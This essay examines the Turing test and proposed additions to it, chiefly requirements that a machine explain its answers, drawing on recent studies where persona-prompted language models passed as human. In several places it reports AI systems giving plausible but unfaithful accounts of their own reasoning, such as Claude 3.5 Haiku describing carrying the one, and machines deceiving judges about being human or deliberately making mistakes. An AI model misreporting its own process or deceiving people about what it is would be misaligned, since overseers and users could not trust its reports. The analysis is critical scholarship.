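# Testing machine intelligence beyond imitation: explanation requirements and other proposed criteria

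## Turing's test and the demands added to it

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test of machine intelligence in 1950. A judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. If the judge cannot do so reliably, the machine passes. For most of the test's history no machine came close, so philosophers' arguments about what a pass would mean were hypothetical. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have now passed in controlled experiments. If talking like a person does not settle whether a machine is intelligent, deciding what else to require of it is now a practical problem. Many proposals would require the machine to explain its answers, but a machine that writes convincing conversation can also write a convincing explanation, whether or not it describes how the machine produced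 the answer.

### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaces it with a game. Answering the original question would require defining "machine" and "think", and if the definitions followed ordinary usage, the answer would depend on an opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and must decide which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator while the woman tries to help, but if she types that she is the woman, the man can type the same thing. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the game was played with a man and a woman.

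Later writers mostly drop the man and the woman from Turing's game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* interprets the game as having a person, a machine and an interrogator, and experimenters usually run that version.

The players communicate in typed text, ideally over a teleprinter, because Turing wanted to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin. The players can discuss almost any subject, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess ending and the sum 34957 + 70764. In his example, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds over the sum and answers 105621, though the correct answer is 105721. A machine that replied instantly and correctly would reveal itself as a machine, so the game rewards resemblance to a person even on tasks that people do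 badly.

Turing's test is behavioural, meaning that the verdict depends only on what a system says or does. Two machines that typed the same words at the same speed would get the same verdict, however differently they worked. Turing knowingly accepted this. He wanted to admit working machines even if their builders, having proceeded largely by experiment, could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. He also conceded that a machine might fail because it thought very differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, but thought it need not trouble anybody if a machine did play the game well. A pass is therefore supposed to count as evidence of intelligence, but a failure proves little about whether a machine can think.

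### Where machines stand

Machines did badly on the Turing test for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entrants to the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest that began in 1991, failed under fairly unsubtle questioning. Occasional successes, such as when the program Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of judges in 2014, came from trials too small to generalise from.

The best evidence that this has changed is an experiment by two cognitive scientists, Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in the journal PNAS in May. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with one human and one machine for up to five minutes, side by side on a split screen, and then had to pick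 the human. Random guessing would be right half the time. A machine's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to test whether interrogators could spot a weak opponent. Some models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. After analysing 1,023 of these games, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 with new Prolific participants. These games lasted fifteen minutes each, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had since retired.

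| Machine | Win rate, undergraduates, 5 min | Win rate, Prolific, 5 min | Win rate, Prolific, 15 min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

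Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. LLaMa met this criterion among the undergraduates, but the evidence is weak, since 49 wins in 108 games are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. The evidence for GPT-4.5 with the persona is stronger because both groups chose it over the real human significantly more often than not. Interrogators also reliably spotted ELIZA, so they cannot simply have been guessing.

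The persona made a large difference. Without it, the undergraduates judged the two stronger models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, to be human significantly less than 50% of the time. But both still met the lower bar set by Turing's forecast that, by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Overall, interrogators were right 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 without the persona and 62% of the time against LLaMa without it.

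*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues, against Jones and Bergen, that GPT-4.5's overall win rate of 73% is too high. If the standard is indistinguishability, a machine should never beat people, and the best possible score is 50%. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ from each other too, so one of two humans may regularly seem the more human to an interrogator. That seems right, but it means interrogators are judging how well a witness fits their own idea of a person, or fails to fit their idea of a machine. Some judged ELIZA to be the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Small talk occurred in 61% of games and questions of knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and one of the better grounds for a correct verdict was that a witness did not know something. Jones and Bergen suggest treating the test as one of humanlikeness, with intelligence only part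 of what it takes to pass.

A much larger study points the same way. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, which appeared in Nature Human Behaviour on October 26, collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks and ran 72,191 trials with 1,916 human judges and 10 automatic ones. In most trials a judge saw a single finished response, or a finished conversation, and said whether it came from a human or a machine. The September 2025 preprint by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the human judges' results task by task:

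| Task | Human responses judged human | Machine responses judged machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captioning an image | 67% | 46% |
| Giving a word in response to a cue | 58% | 47% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% | 61% |
| Naming three things in an image | 53% | 63% |
| Moving the eyes over an image | 63% | 50% |

In all three language tasks, judges took more than half of the machine responses for human ones. But these judges could not ask questions, a large departure from Turing's game. When the team built a phone app in which a judge questioned a human and GPT-3.5 Turbo live, the judges were right every time. According to Antipov (2026), in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*, there were only ten such conversations, and the model sometimes gave itself away by declining a question on the ground that it was an AI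 program. In a follow-up with 28 participants and a LLaMA model whose safeguards the team had disabled, judges made some mistakes but did better as conversations grew longer. The systems in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are better evidence of what is already possible than of the limit.

The automatic judges add a complication. Most were simple statistical classifiers that Zhang and colleagues had trained on labelled examples, an advantage the human judges mostly lacked, and on most tasks they did better than people. BlenderBot, a chatbot whose conversation lines gave human judges the most trouble, was the easiest for the classifier to catch. So a machine can be indistinguishable from a person to one judge and obvious to another. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, build this into a formal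 definition. Let a judge D face either the target B or an imitator A, each with probability 1/2. Then A passes, relative to D, if

Pr[D identifies its partner correctly] ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is whatever small advantage over guessing one is willing to ignore. Change D and the result may change. Nothing in the formula refers to how A produces its messages.

### How a language model produces an answer

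A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of stored numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over a vast amount of text until the network predicts well what comes next. In the process, the network acquires methods of solving problems that its developers did not design and mostly do not understand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges this about the company's own models. To answer a question, the network breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each into a list of numbers. It then combines these lists with the weights, layer after layer, to produce new lists of numbers called activations. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the system selects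 one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. The activations differ from one question to the next, but the weights stay the same. The computation that produced the answer consists of the activations that arose between the question and the end of the answer, and the way each set of them led to the next.

When someone then asks the model why it gave that answer, the model generates its reply the same way, token by token, with the question and the answer now part of its input. This explanation comes from a new computation, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it describes the earlier one. A chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, is different because it is part of the input from which the model computes its answer. It can therefore influence the answer, though it may not include everything that did.

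### What an explanation can be right about

Suppose a model is asked for 36 + 59 and answers 95. When asked why, it writes that 6 and 9 make 15, so it put down the 5, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is a sound justification, since it shows why the answer is right, but it would be just as sound if the model had looked the sum up in a table or guessed.

The same sentences can be false as a process account, an account of how the system reached 95. They seem to be false for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the model's activations during addition and found two parallel calculations, one for the rough size of the sum and the other for its exact last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one.

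Researchers call a process account faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. The computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew the distinction in this form in 2020. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, adopt their definition of faithfulness and warn that a model can produce a reasonable-sounding explanation that doesn't meet it. The story about carrying the one is plausible because most readers learned that method at school, but it is not faithful. An account that described finding a rough total and a separate last digit would be faithful, though many people would find it odd.

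A rule that the machine must "explain its answer" could be any of several tests, some much harder to administer than others. A judge can check a justification of 95 with pencil and paper, and can tell whether an account sounds convincing just by reading it. To find out whether the account is faithful, the judge needs evidence about the computation, which a fluent reply does not provide by itself.

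### Four views of what to require

Some hold that conversation is a sufficient test if the questioning is searching; Turing himself likened it to an oral examination. Others hold that the machine must explain itself, and the psychologists Philip Johnson-Laird and Marco Ragni have proposed asking a program about its own reasoning. A third group distrusts anything a machine says about itself and wants researchers to examine its inner process directly through interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activations how it produces its outputs. A fourth group would drop imitation and test abilities instead, measuring what a system can do or learn. An August 2026 article in *Science* likewise urges the field to stop asking whether an AI system can imitate, match or replace a human, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from the Cambridge research centre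 CHIA.

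## The view that conversation is test enough

A demand for explanations may add nothing to Turing's test, because the test as he described it already contains one. The clearest example is his reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a British neurosurgeon. Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt", and could "not only write it but know that it had written it". He dismissed artificial signals of pleasure or grief as "an easy contrivance". Turing imagined an examiner who questions the machine about its sonnet and makes it defend its choice of words.

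### The examination on a sonnet

Turing pointed out that a viva voce, or oral examination, is the imitation game with one player left out. Examiners use it to find out whether somebody really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the machine's sonnet begins with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan, which is right because the line would be a syllable short. A machine that had only stored the sonnet couldn't answer, because the poem contains no explanation of its wording. Turing took Jefferson's "easy contrivance" to mean a device like that, such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

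But "it wouldn't scan" could be a stock reply. A program could give it whenever anyone proposed a change to a line of verse, and it would often be right. The examiner therefore suggests "a winter's day", which does scan. Now the machine needs an objection that doesn't depend on metre, and it answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

The examiner then seems to change the subject and asks whether Mr Pickwick, the hero of a Dickens novel, reminds the machine of Christmas. "In a way," it says. Someone preparing a machine to discuss this one sonnet would be unlikely to include Dickens. The question is also a trap, because Christmas is a winter's day, and the examiner doubts that Mr Pickwick would mind the comparison. A program that handled each question separately could not answer this objection, which depends on how its earlier answers fit together. The machine replies that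 the examiner can't be serious, and that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

Choosing each question based on the last reply is a stricter test than requiring an explanation with every answer, because nobody can prepare for such questions the way they could prepare an explanation. Turing did not know whether Jefferson would still call the machine's answers mere signals, but he doubted that Jefferson would call the machine an easy contrivance if it kept giving answers as good as these.

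The machine's reasons, however, justify its choice of words rather than describe how it made that choice. "It wouldn't scan" shows why "summer's" is the better word, whether or not metre influenced the machine. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, takes the dialogue to imply that one should be able to ask a system why it said something, but he questions whether one should trust the reply. He recalls that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation, and ChatGPT cited the woman's first name, Vera. When Rapaport asked how Fortnow knew this was really an explanation, Fortnow answered that the best one could hope for was "an overly simplified view of its reasoning". A simplified explanation would still be enough for Turing's examiner, who wants to know whether the candidate understands the poem. A good defence of the wording is evidence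 of understanding even if the candidate thought of it only afterwards.

### Other minds

Someone who agrees with Jefferson could watch a machine do brilliantly in the viva and still object that it feels nothing. In the most extreme form of this objection, Turing replied, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man, so each of us would have to doubt that anybody else thinks. Instead, Turing wrote, we usually have "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most of Jefferson's supporters to drop the objection rather than accept its conclusion about other people. He agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but did not believe that anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether a machine could think.

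If we credit people with thought because of how they behave, we need a reason to deny it to a machine that behaves the same way. This argument is about consistency and does not prove that any machine has a mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing would be satisfied if we had just as much reason to suppose that machines think as we have to suppose that other people do.

The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* argues that we credit people with thought first because they look human, and only then because they respond coherently. This reply is partly fair. I know from my own case that one human being thinks, and other people are built much as I am, so I have evidence about them that I lack about a machine. But a human body is not enough to pass a viva. Examiners assume the candidate can think, and they still fail one who cannot defend the thesis. Turing's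 comparison therefore works better for judging whether a machine understands a particular subject than for judging whether it has a mind at all, since examiners never have to ask that about a person.

### Dennett on unrestricted questioning

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that most people badly underestimate how hard a conversation can be. They "mis-imagine the test by orders of magnitude", he wrote in *Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004), a reprint of a 1985 essay. Because no subject is off limits, an interrogator can test any competence that shows itself in words, in an order the machine can't predict.

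Dennett compared the Turing test to a mock test for being a great city. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. Those things do not make a city great, but a city that offers them all on an ordinary day almost certainly offers thousands of others. A small town that knew the list could cheat by arranging just those items. Letting the interrogator ask anything guards against this kind of cheating. No real machine could memorise every possible conversation, so a machine can prepare only by acquiring the abilities being tested.

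In *Turing Tests*, a message to an early internet discussion group, Firschein (1986) quotes Dennett's view that Turing meant the test as a "philosophical conversation-stopper", offered in the spirit of "Put up or shut up!". Firschein also reports Dennett's conclusions that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions are everywhere. The condition "if well used" matters because an interrogator who may ask anything but only makes small talk tests almost nothing. Rapaport borrows Dennett's terms for the two styles of questioning, "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and thinks that language models have satisfied only the judges who settle for friendly conversation.

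Turing's own remarks about judges seem to conflict with the demand for exacting ones. His forecast was about an average interrogator, and in 1952 he said that the jury should not be expert about machines. The two demands are compatible if, as Rapaport suggests, a judge can be ignorant of computers and still have exacting standards for intelligence. The examiner in the sonnet dialogue is such a judge, because he asks probing questions about a poem that require no knowledge of computers.

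### Gonçalves on what the game was for

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing was conducting a thought experiment within a longer argument. Many complaints about the test assume instead that he was designing a benchmark. Turing spends little more than three of his paper's 28 pages proposing the imitation game, and more than eighteen replying to objections and setting out his plan for machines that learn. He also changes the rules as the paper goes on. Gonçalves explains these changes as concessions to the people Turing was trying to persuade, though critics have put them down to carelessness.

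Conversation was such a concession. In a 1948 report, Turing had described an earlier imitation game played at chess. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) recounts that a rather poor player faced either another poor player or a chess procedure that a human operator worked out on paper, and had to say which. Gonçalves writes that Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess in 1949 as bound by rules and insisted on mastery of language. So Turing took the ability that his opponents treated as the mark of thought and asked what they would say if a machine had it. Such an argument can succeed before anyone has built the machine, and a badly run contest does not refute it.

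I doubt that this is a complete account, because Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes the experiment to be building a machine that learns to answer unrestricted questions as a person would. Even on that reading, someone has to question the machine to find out whether it can do so.

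Gonçalves also holds that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. This would exclude ELIZA, because Joseph Weizenbaum wrote its canned prompts to see whether people would attribute intelligence to a very simple program. Gonçalves cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically produced a structure planned in advance. Turing's 1950 paper is less strict, since it describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that would "deliberately introduce mistakes" in arithmetic to confuse the interrogator. If the rule holds, it bears on the recent passes, because although language models learn from text in general and not for the game, the persona that raised their scores so much looks like special coaching.

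### Has anyone held the examination?

When GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than real people were, most interrogators were making small talk rather than asking the probing questions of an oral exam. Jones and Bergen's (2025) preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reports that the median game had eight messages in 4.2 minutes. Turing's sample dialogue about a sonnet also has eight messages, so a short game leaves room for some searching questions, but few interrogators asked them. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* says that a machine with such results has passed only "a very simple version of the Turing test".

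Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran games without a time limit at a New Zealand university. In 37 games, an interrogator questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo. In another 37, the interrogator questioned a woman and a man pretending to be a woman, which supplied the benchmark, as in Turing's original game. Interrogators chose wrongly in 21 of the games with the man and in only one with the machine. On average, they took about 14 minutes to identify the machine and 24 minutes to decide between the man and the woman.

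Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature, and suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier results. I don't think their evidence shows this. GPT-4-Turbo was an old model by the time they published, and they prompted it to chat, keep its answers to two sentences and make frequent grammatical mistakes. The length of a game did not significantly predict whether the interrogator was right. And GPT-5 still passed in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, about as long as the average game in New Zealand, so extra time alone is evidently not enough to expose a newer model. None of these studies required questioning like that of Turing's examiner, who follows up each answer with a harder question.

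A defender of the test can therefore say that the recent passes were of an easier test, but this only postpones the difficulty, because models now handle Turing's kind of question well. Rapaport, who is no enthusiast, observes that almost anyone can have a conversation with a language model much like the ones Turing imagined. An examiner today would have to pick a different poem from the one in Turing's dialogue, which has been in print for decades and which models have very probably trained on.

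A harder examination would also separate understanding from passing as human, which Turing conflated. An expert who questions a model about poetry, then tax law, then organic chemistry may well identify it as a machine, because no person knows so much about all three. The model would then lose the imitation game for reasons unrelated to any failure of understanding. A defender who cares about understanding should drop the second player, as Turing did in the sonnet dialogue, and judge the answers by the standards that examiners apply to people.

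### If a machine passes the harder version

Suppose a machine passes under sustained questioning by people who know their subjects and are trying to catch it out. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, says that success is arguably sufficient for thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the weaker claim that repeated success would give us at least prima facie reason to think we were in the presence of intelligence, though further evidence could still defeat that reason. Anyone who defends conversation as a sufficient test has to accept at least the weaker claim. Dennett's essay set out to show that the task was so huge that no computer was likely ever to manage it. Success at such a hard task should count for more than success at an easier one.

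The defender could ask for a longer or tougher test instead. This is reasonable up to a point, since Turing's five minutes and 70% were part of his forecast, not the test itself. But anyone who makes the test harder after every pass is no longer testing anything. Gonçalves describes a related habit, the "AI effect", in which people say that a task requires intelligence until a machine does it, and then decide that it never did. He accepts that language models pass the Turing test, and considers it a discovery that a system can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He asks who would have said, before that happened, that learning and using language required no intelligence.

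Someone who thinks conversation is test enough cannot consistently accept a machine's answers and then fail it for how it produced them. Rapaport comes close to doing this. He holds that how a system passes is irrelevant, because a judge responds only to its output. But when he lists what language models lack, he objects that they seem to make inferences without a reasoning module and that they have no explicit system for representing knowledge. No conversation could reveal either fact, so a judge who relied on them would be treating conversation as an insufficient test.

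## The view that a machine must explain itself

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher and one of Turing's closest associates, thought that a machine that had learned something should be able to teach it. In 1988 he proposed three criteria for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn to do tasks from examples. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it sees more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also state what it has learned in symbols, for instance as a list of rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach its rules to a person, who must then do the task better than someone who studied the same examples without help.

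Language models easily meet the weak criterion, but they store what they learn in weights, which nobody can read as rules. Unlike most explanation requirements, the ultra-strong criterion doesn't require anyone to judge the explanation itself. It depends instead on the pupil's score on new cases, which an impressive but empty explanation won't improve.

### Teaching students a disguised rule

For nearly thirty years nobody documented a test of the ultra-strong criterion, mainly because researchers had no agreed way to measure whether a person had understood a rule. The team that first ran one, in December 2016, took its measure from the comprehension exercises that schoolchildren do. On this measure, a group of people S understands a rule to the extent that its members can apply it correctly to new cases after studying it briefly. Write C(S, E) for the average accuracy of people who have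 seen only a set of examples E, and C(S, M(E)) for the average accuracy of people who have seen the rules that a program M learned from those examples. The program meets Michie's criterion if

C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E).

The researchers used Metagol, a program that takes examples and background facts and writes rules in Prolog, a logic-based programming language. Metagol had to learn that a grandparent is a parent of a parent, where a parent is a mother or a father. Because everyone already knows this, the researchers disguised it as made-up chemistry, replacing people's names with codes and "grandparent" with a chemical term.

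The participants were 43 cognitive science undergraduates at the University of Osnabrück who knew some logic and Prolog. Of these, 22 first tried to find the rule from the examples and answered seven questions about new cases. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven more similar questions. The other 21 did an unrelated task before seeing the rules. Thirteen of the 22 tried to write the rule down, and only one got it right. Excluding that student, the group averaged 1.76 correct answers before seeing the rules and 5.24 afterwards. The students who did the unrelated task averaged 4.33 after seeing the rules, which was not significantly different.

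Practice can't explain most of this gain, because students who had no practice still did far better than those working from examples alone. But the starting score is oddly low. Five of the seven questions asked only whether a relation held, so random guessing would get 2.5 of them right on average. Many students presumably declined to guess when they had no idea, and the rules may have made them more willing to answer as well as better informed, though the improvement is large even compared with random guessing.

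These students could read the notation, and people who can't might learn nothing from the same rule. In an earlier experiment with 78 Osnabrück students, the same team found that those who could say in everyday terms what a program defined answered more questions about it correctly. Only 32 students recognised the definition of "ancestor", which is short but refers to itself.

Metagol's rules are also the rules a computer would run to classify a new case, so nobody had to ask whether they were faithful to how cases were classified. A language model's explanation can differ from the way it reaches its answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku can teach carrying the one, which is a good rule for teaching a child to add, but the model does not seem to add that way itself. A machine could therefore meet the ultra-strong criterion with an explanation that is useful but gives a false account of how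 the machine works.

### The cost of sounding human

A machine that explained itself as well as Michie wanted might lose the imitation game because of it. *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, a review of a conference collection to which Michie contributed, describes his reasoning. Builders of expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's judgement, want them to explain how they reach their conclusions. Human specialists are often bad at this, which is one reason their knowledge proved so hard to transfer to programs. A judge comparing the two may spot the program because it is too good at explaining, which Michie called superarticulacy.

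In *Turing's Test and Conscious Thought* (1992), Michie also argues that a test based only on what the examinee says misses important components of human thinking and would need substantial extension to include them. If specialists cannot put much of what they know into words, questioning them will not reveal it, and a machine could match their conversation without matching their thinking.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote to Michie after reading the paper and agreed that people's observation of their own mental processes is "very spotty" (McCarthy, 1990). But he guessed that evolution had not produced some feasible forms of introspection, and he saw every reason to build them into programs. He also believed that no machine would pass even the simple form of Turing's test unless its designers explicitly built in consciousness. The recent passes count against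 that belief, since GPT-4.5 learned to converse from text and nobody wrote a consciousness component for it. They don't affect his point about introspection. If he was right about that, it would be a mistake to excuse machines from explaining themselves just because people do it badly.

An imitation test can reward a false explanation as well as an inarticulate one. Stacewicz and Sołoducha (2024), in *The Turing Test and the Issue of Trust in AI Systems*, point out that a machine passes Turing's test by giving the explanation a human would give, even if it works in some other way. They see an irreducible contradiction between requiring a machine to be indistinguishable from a person and requiring it to answer honestly about what it is and can do.

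Their own concern is trust, which intelligence does not guarantee, since a clever machine may use its cleverness against us. They set four conditions for a test of trustworthy AI:

- The judge checks whether the machine can explain its decisions.
- The test is not purely imitative, so the judge cares whether an explanation is consistent and suits the task, and gives credit for original ones that no person would have offered.
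- The test is not purely behavioural. The judge knows the system's internal rules and compares the explanations with them.
- The judge tests whether the machine can learn, by giving it new knowledge or worked solutions and seeing whether it adopts a better way of operating.

The conditions rest on what Stacewicz and Sołoducha call the principle of limited trust. A sensible user assumes that the machine will sometimes be wrong and wants to know whether anyone can correct it. If a system makes a bad decision but identifies the algorithm that led to it, the user need not lose all trust in the system, because a programmer now knows what to repair. This is a good argument only for faithful explanations, because if the system identifies the wrong algorithm, the programmer will repair the wrong part.

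Stacewicz and Sołoducha also think that explanations give users strong reason to believe that the system monitors itself and can correct its mistakes. This doesn't follow for language models. A model writes an explanation the same way it writes everything else, so a fluent explanation isn't evidence of a separate monitor. Stacewicz and Sołoducha acknowledge a tension between the last two conditions. Learning changes a system's internal parameters in ways that improve its results but mean nothing to a human reader, so the better a machine learns, the harder it may be for a judge to know its rules. They suggest keeping a log of the changes and using it for both learning and explaining. In a large neural network, though, the log would record billions of small adjustments to weights, and somebody would still have to work out what they meant.

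### Criteria for a working programme

Communicating with Computers, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, supported machines that work with people on open-ended tasks, such as writing stories, composing music, building with blocks and exploring the molecular mechanisms of cancer. The programme needed criteria that evaluators could apply to actual systems, but these tasks have no answer key. Evaluators from the non-profit organisation MITRE therefore listed observable signs that a collaboration was going well. *Hallmarks of Human-Machine Collaboration* (Kozierok, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2021) groups five of these signs under the heading "Provision of Rationale".

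| Label | Sign of success | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RA-1 | The machine can output a readable trace of the processes it ran, sufficient for evaluators | The process |
| RA-2 | The machine says which sources and methods it used for a response or action | The process |
| RA-3 | The machine gives reasons that make sense to its human partner | Plausibility |
| RA-4 | The machine answers questions about its reasoning, sources or methods | Depends on the question |
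| RA-5 | The human partner knows when to trust the machine | The effect on the partner |

The third column is an interpretation, but it shows how much the five differ. Evaluators can ask people whether reasons make sense to them, and Kozierok and colleagues used questionnaires for some of their other signs. For others, they counted the machine's successes and failures in the session logs. A questionnaire about reasons would show only that people found them plausible, but evaluators can also check the reasons against the trace.

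A readable trace is practical when programmers wrote each component and know what it does. A complete trace of a language model would consist of all its activations, which nobody could read. A chain of thought is readable but may be incomplete.

RA-5 is the closest to Michie's idea because it concerns the effect on the person. One could test it by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers, some with the machine's explanations and some without. Good explanations should lead people to accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. A machine that defended its mistakes persuasively would do badly, even if people liked its explanations.

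### Asking a program about its own reasoning

None of the DARPA criteria requires a machine to reason as people do. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2023) make this their criterion in *What Should Replace the Turing Test?*. They write that chatbots pass Turing's test but do not think. They propose treating a program as a participant in a psychological study to find out whether it reasons the way humans do.

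The study begins with inferences on which people's judgments differ from standard logic. In its example, the experimenter asks whether Ann's being intelligent implies that she is intelligent or rich, or both. In standard logic, a conclusion follows if it is true in every case in which the premise is true. If Ann is intelligent, she may or may not also be rich, but "Ann is intelligent or rich, or both" is true in either case, so the inference is valid. The same rule allows someone to infer from "it is raining" that either it is raining or there is a rhinoceros in the bath.

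People reject inferences such as "Ann is intelligent; therefore, she is intelligent or rich, or both." According to Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people reason by imagining the possibilities that a statement refers to. The conclusion here refers to three possibilities, including one in which Ann is rich but not intelligent. The premise doesn't support any possibility in which she is rich, so the conclusion seems unjustified. People also accept some inferences that standard modal logics, the logics of possibility and necessity, do not allow. For example, they infer from "It is cold or cloudy" that it is possibly cold. These logics do not allow this inference because "It is cold or cloudy" could be true on a cloudy day that could not possibly be cold.

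A program that followed standard logic perfectly would therefore get both questions wrong by Johnson-Laird and Ragni's standard, and would fail at once. This is reasonable given what they are asking, since a flawless logician does not reason as most people do. But it makes their proposal a poor test of intelligence in general. Turing at least said that a machine might fail his game and still think. Some people would also fail Johnson-Laird and Ragni's test, since anyone fresh from a logic course may well say that the conclusion about Ann follows.

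If a program rejects the inference, the experimenter moves to the second step and asks why the conclusion doesn't follow. Johnson-Laird and Ragni would take an answer like "Nothing in the premise supports the possibility that Ann is rich" as a sign of human-like reasoning. They call this step introspection and say it tests the program's understanding of how it reasons. But the answer mentions only the premise and the conclusion, so it justifies rejecting the inference, and a program could give it without having imagined any possibilities.

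The expected answer also fits Johnson-Laird and Ragni's own theory of mental models fairly closely. A sensible person might instead reject the inference because it would be strange to tell someone that Ann is intelligent or rich when you know she is intelligent. This explanation is based on how people normally talk to each other, and it is just as human. Johnson-Laird and Ragni admit that the mechanisms of human reasoning are controversial, so an examiner who accepted only answers that fit their theory would be marking candidates on an unsettled question.

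The third step is to read the program's source code. Johnson-Laird and Ragni would regard the evidence as decisive if the code contained the main components of programs known to simulate human reasoning, and a program that works on quite different principles would fail. The components they list are a fast intuitive system, a slower deliberative system that can withdraw conclusions when the evidence refutes them, and a system that adjusts the meaning of words like "or" to the context.

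If the program relies on deep learning, the kind of machine learning that produces large neural networks, they call the answer "equivocal", at least until another algorithm can explain how it reasons. They do not elaborate, but the difficulty is that a language model's source code specifies how to combine numbers, and is much the same whether the model reasons well or badly. Anything that corresponds to an intuitive or a deliberative system would have to be in the weights.

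The second step, which asks a program about its own reasoning, therefore adds little for a conventional program, because the source code already shows how it reasons. A language model's source code does not show this, so the model's answers about itself are the main evidence left. Johnson-Laird and Ragni evidently do not think such answers are enough, since they included a third step.

### Quantum gravity and the story behind it

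In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a test that requires a machine to make a major discovery and explain how it did so. He was speaking at a public event to David Deutsch, a British physicist and pioneer of quantum computing who doubts that present methods lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intellectual abilities of a person. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it…* reports that Altman imagined a future GPT-8 that "figured out quantum gravity", the theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model could also explain how it did this, which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on that one. Asked whether this would convince him, Deutsch answered "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test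 For True AGI*.

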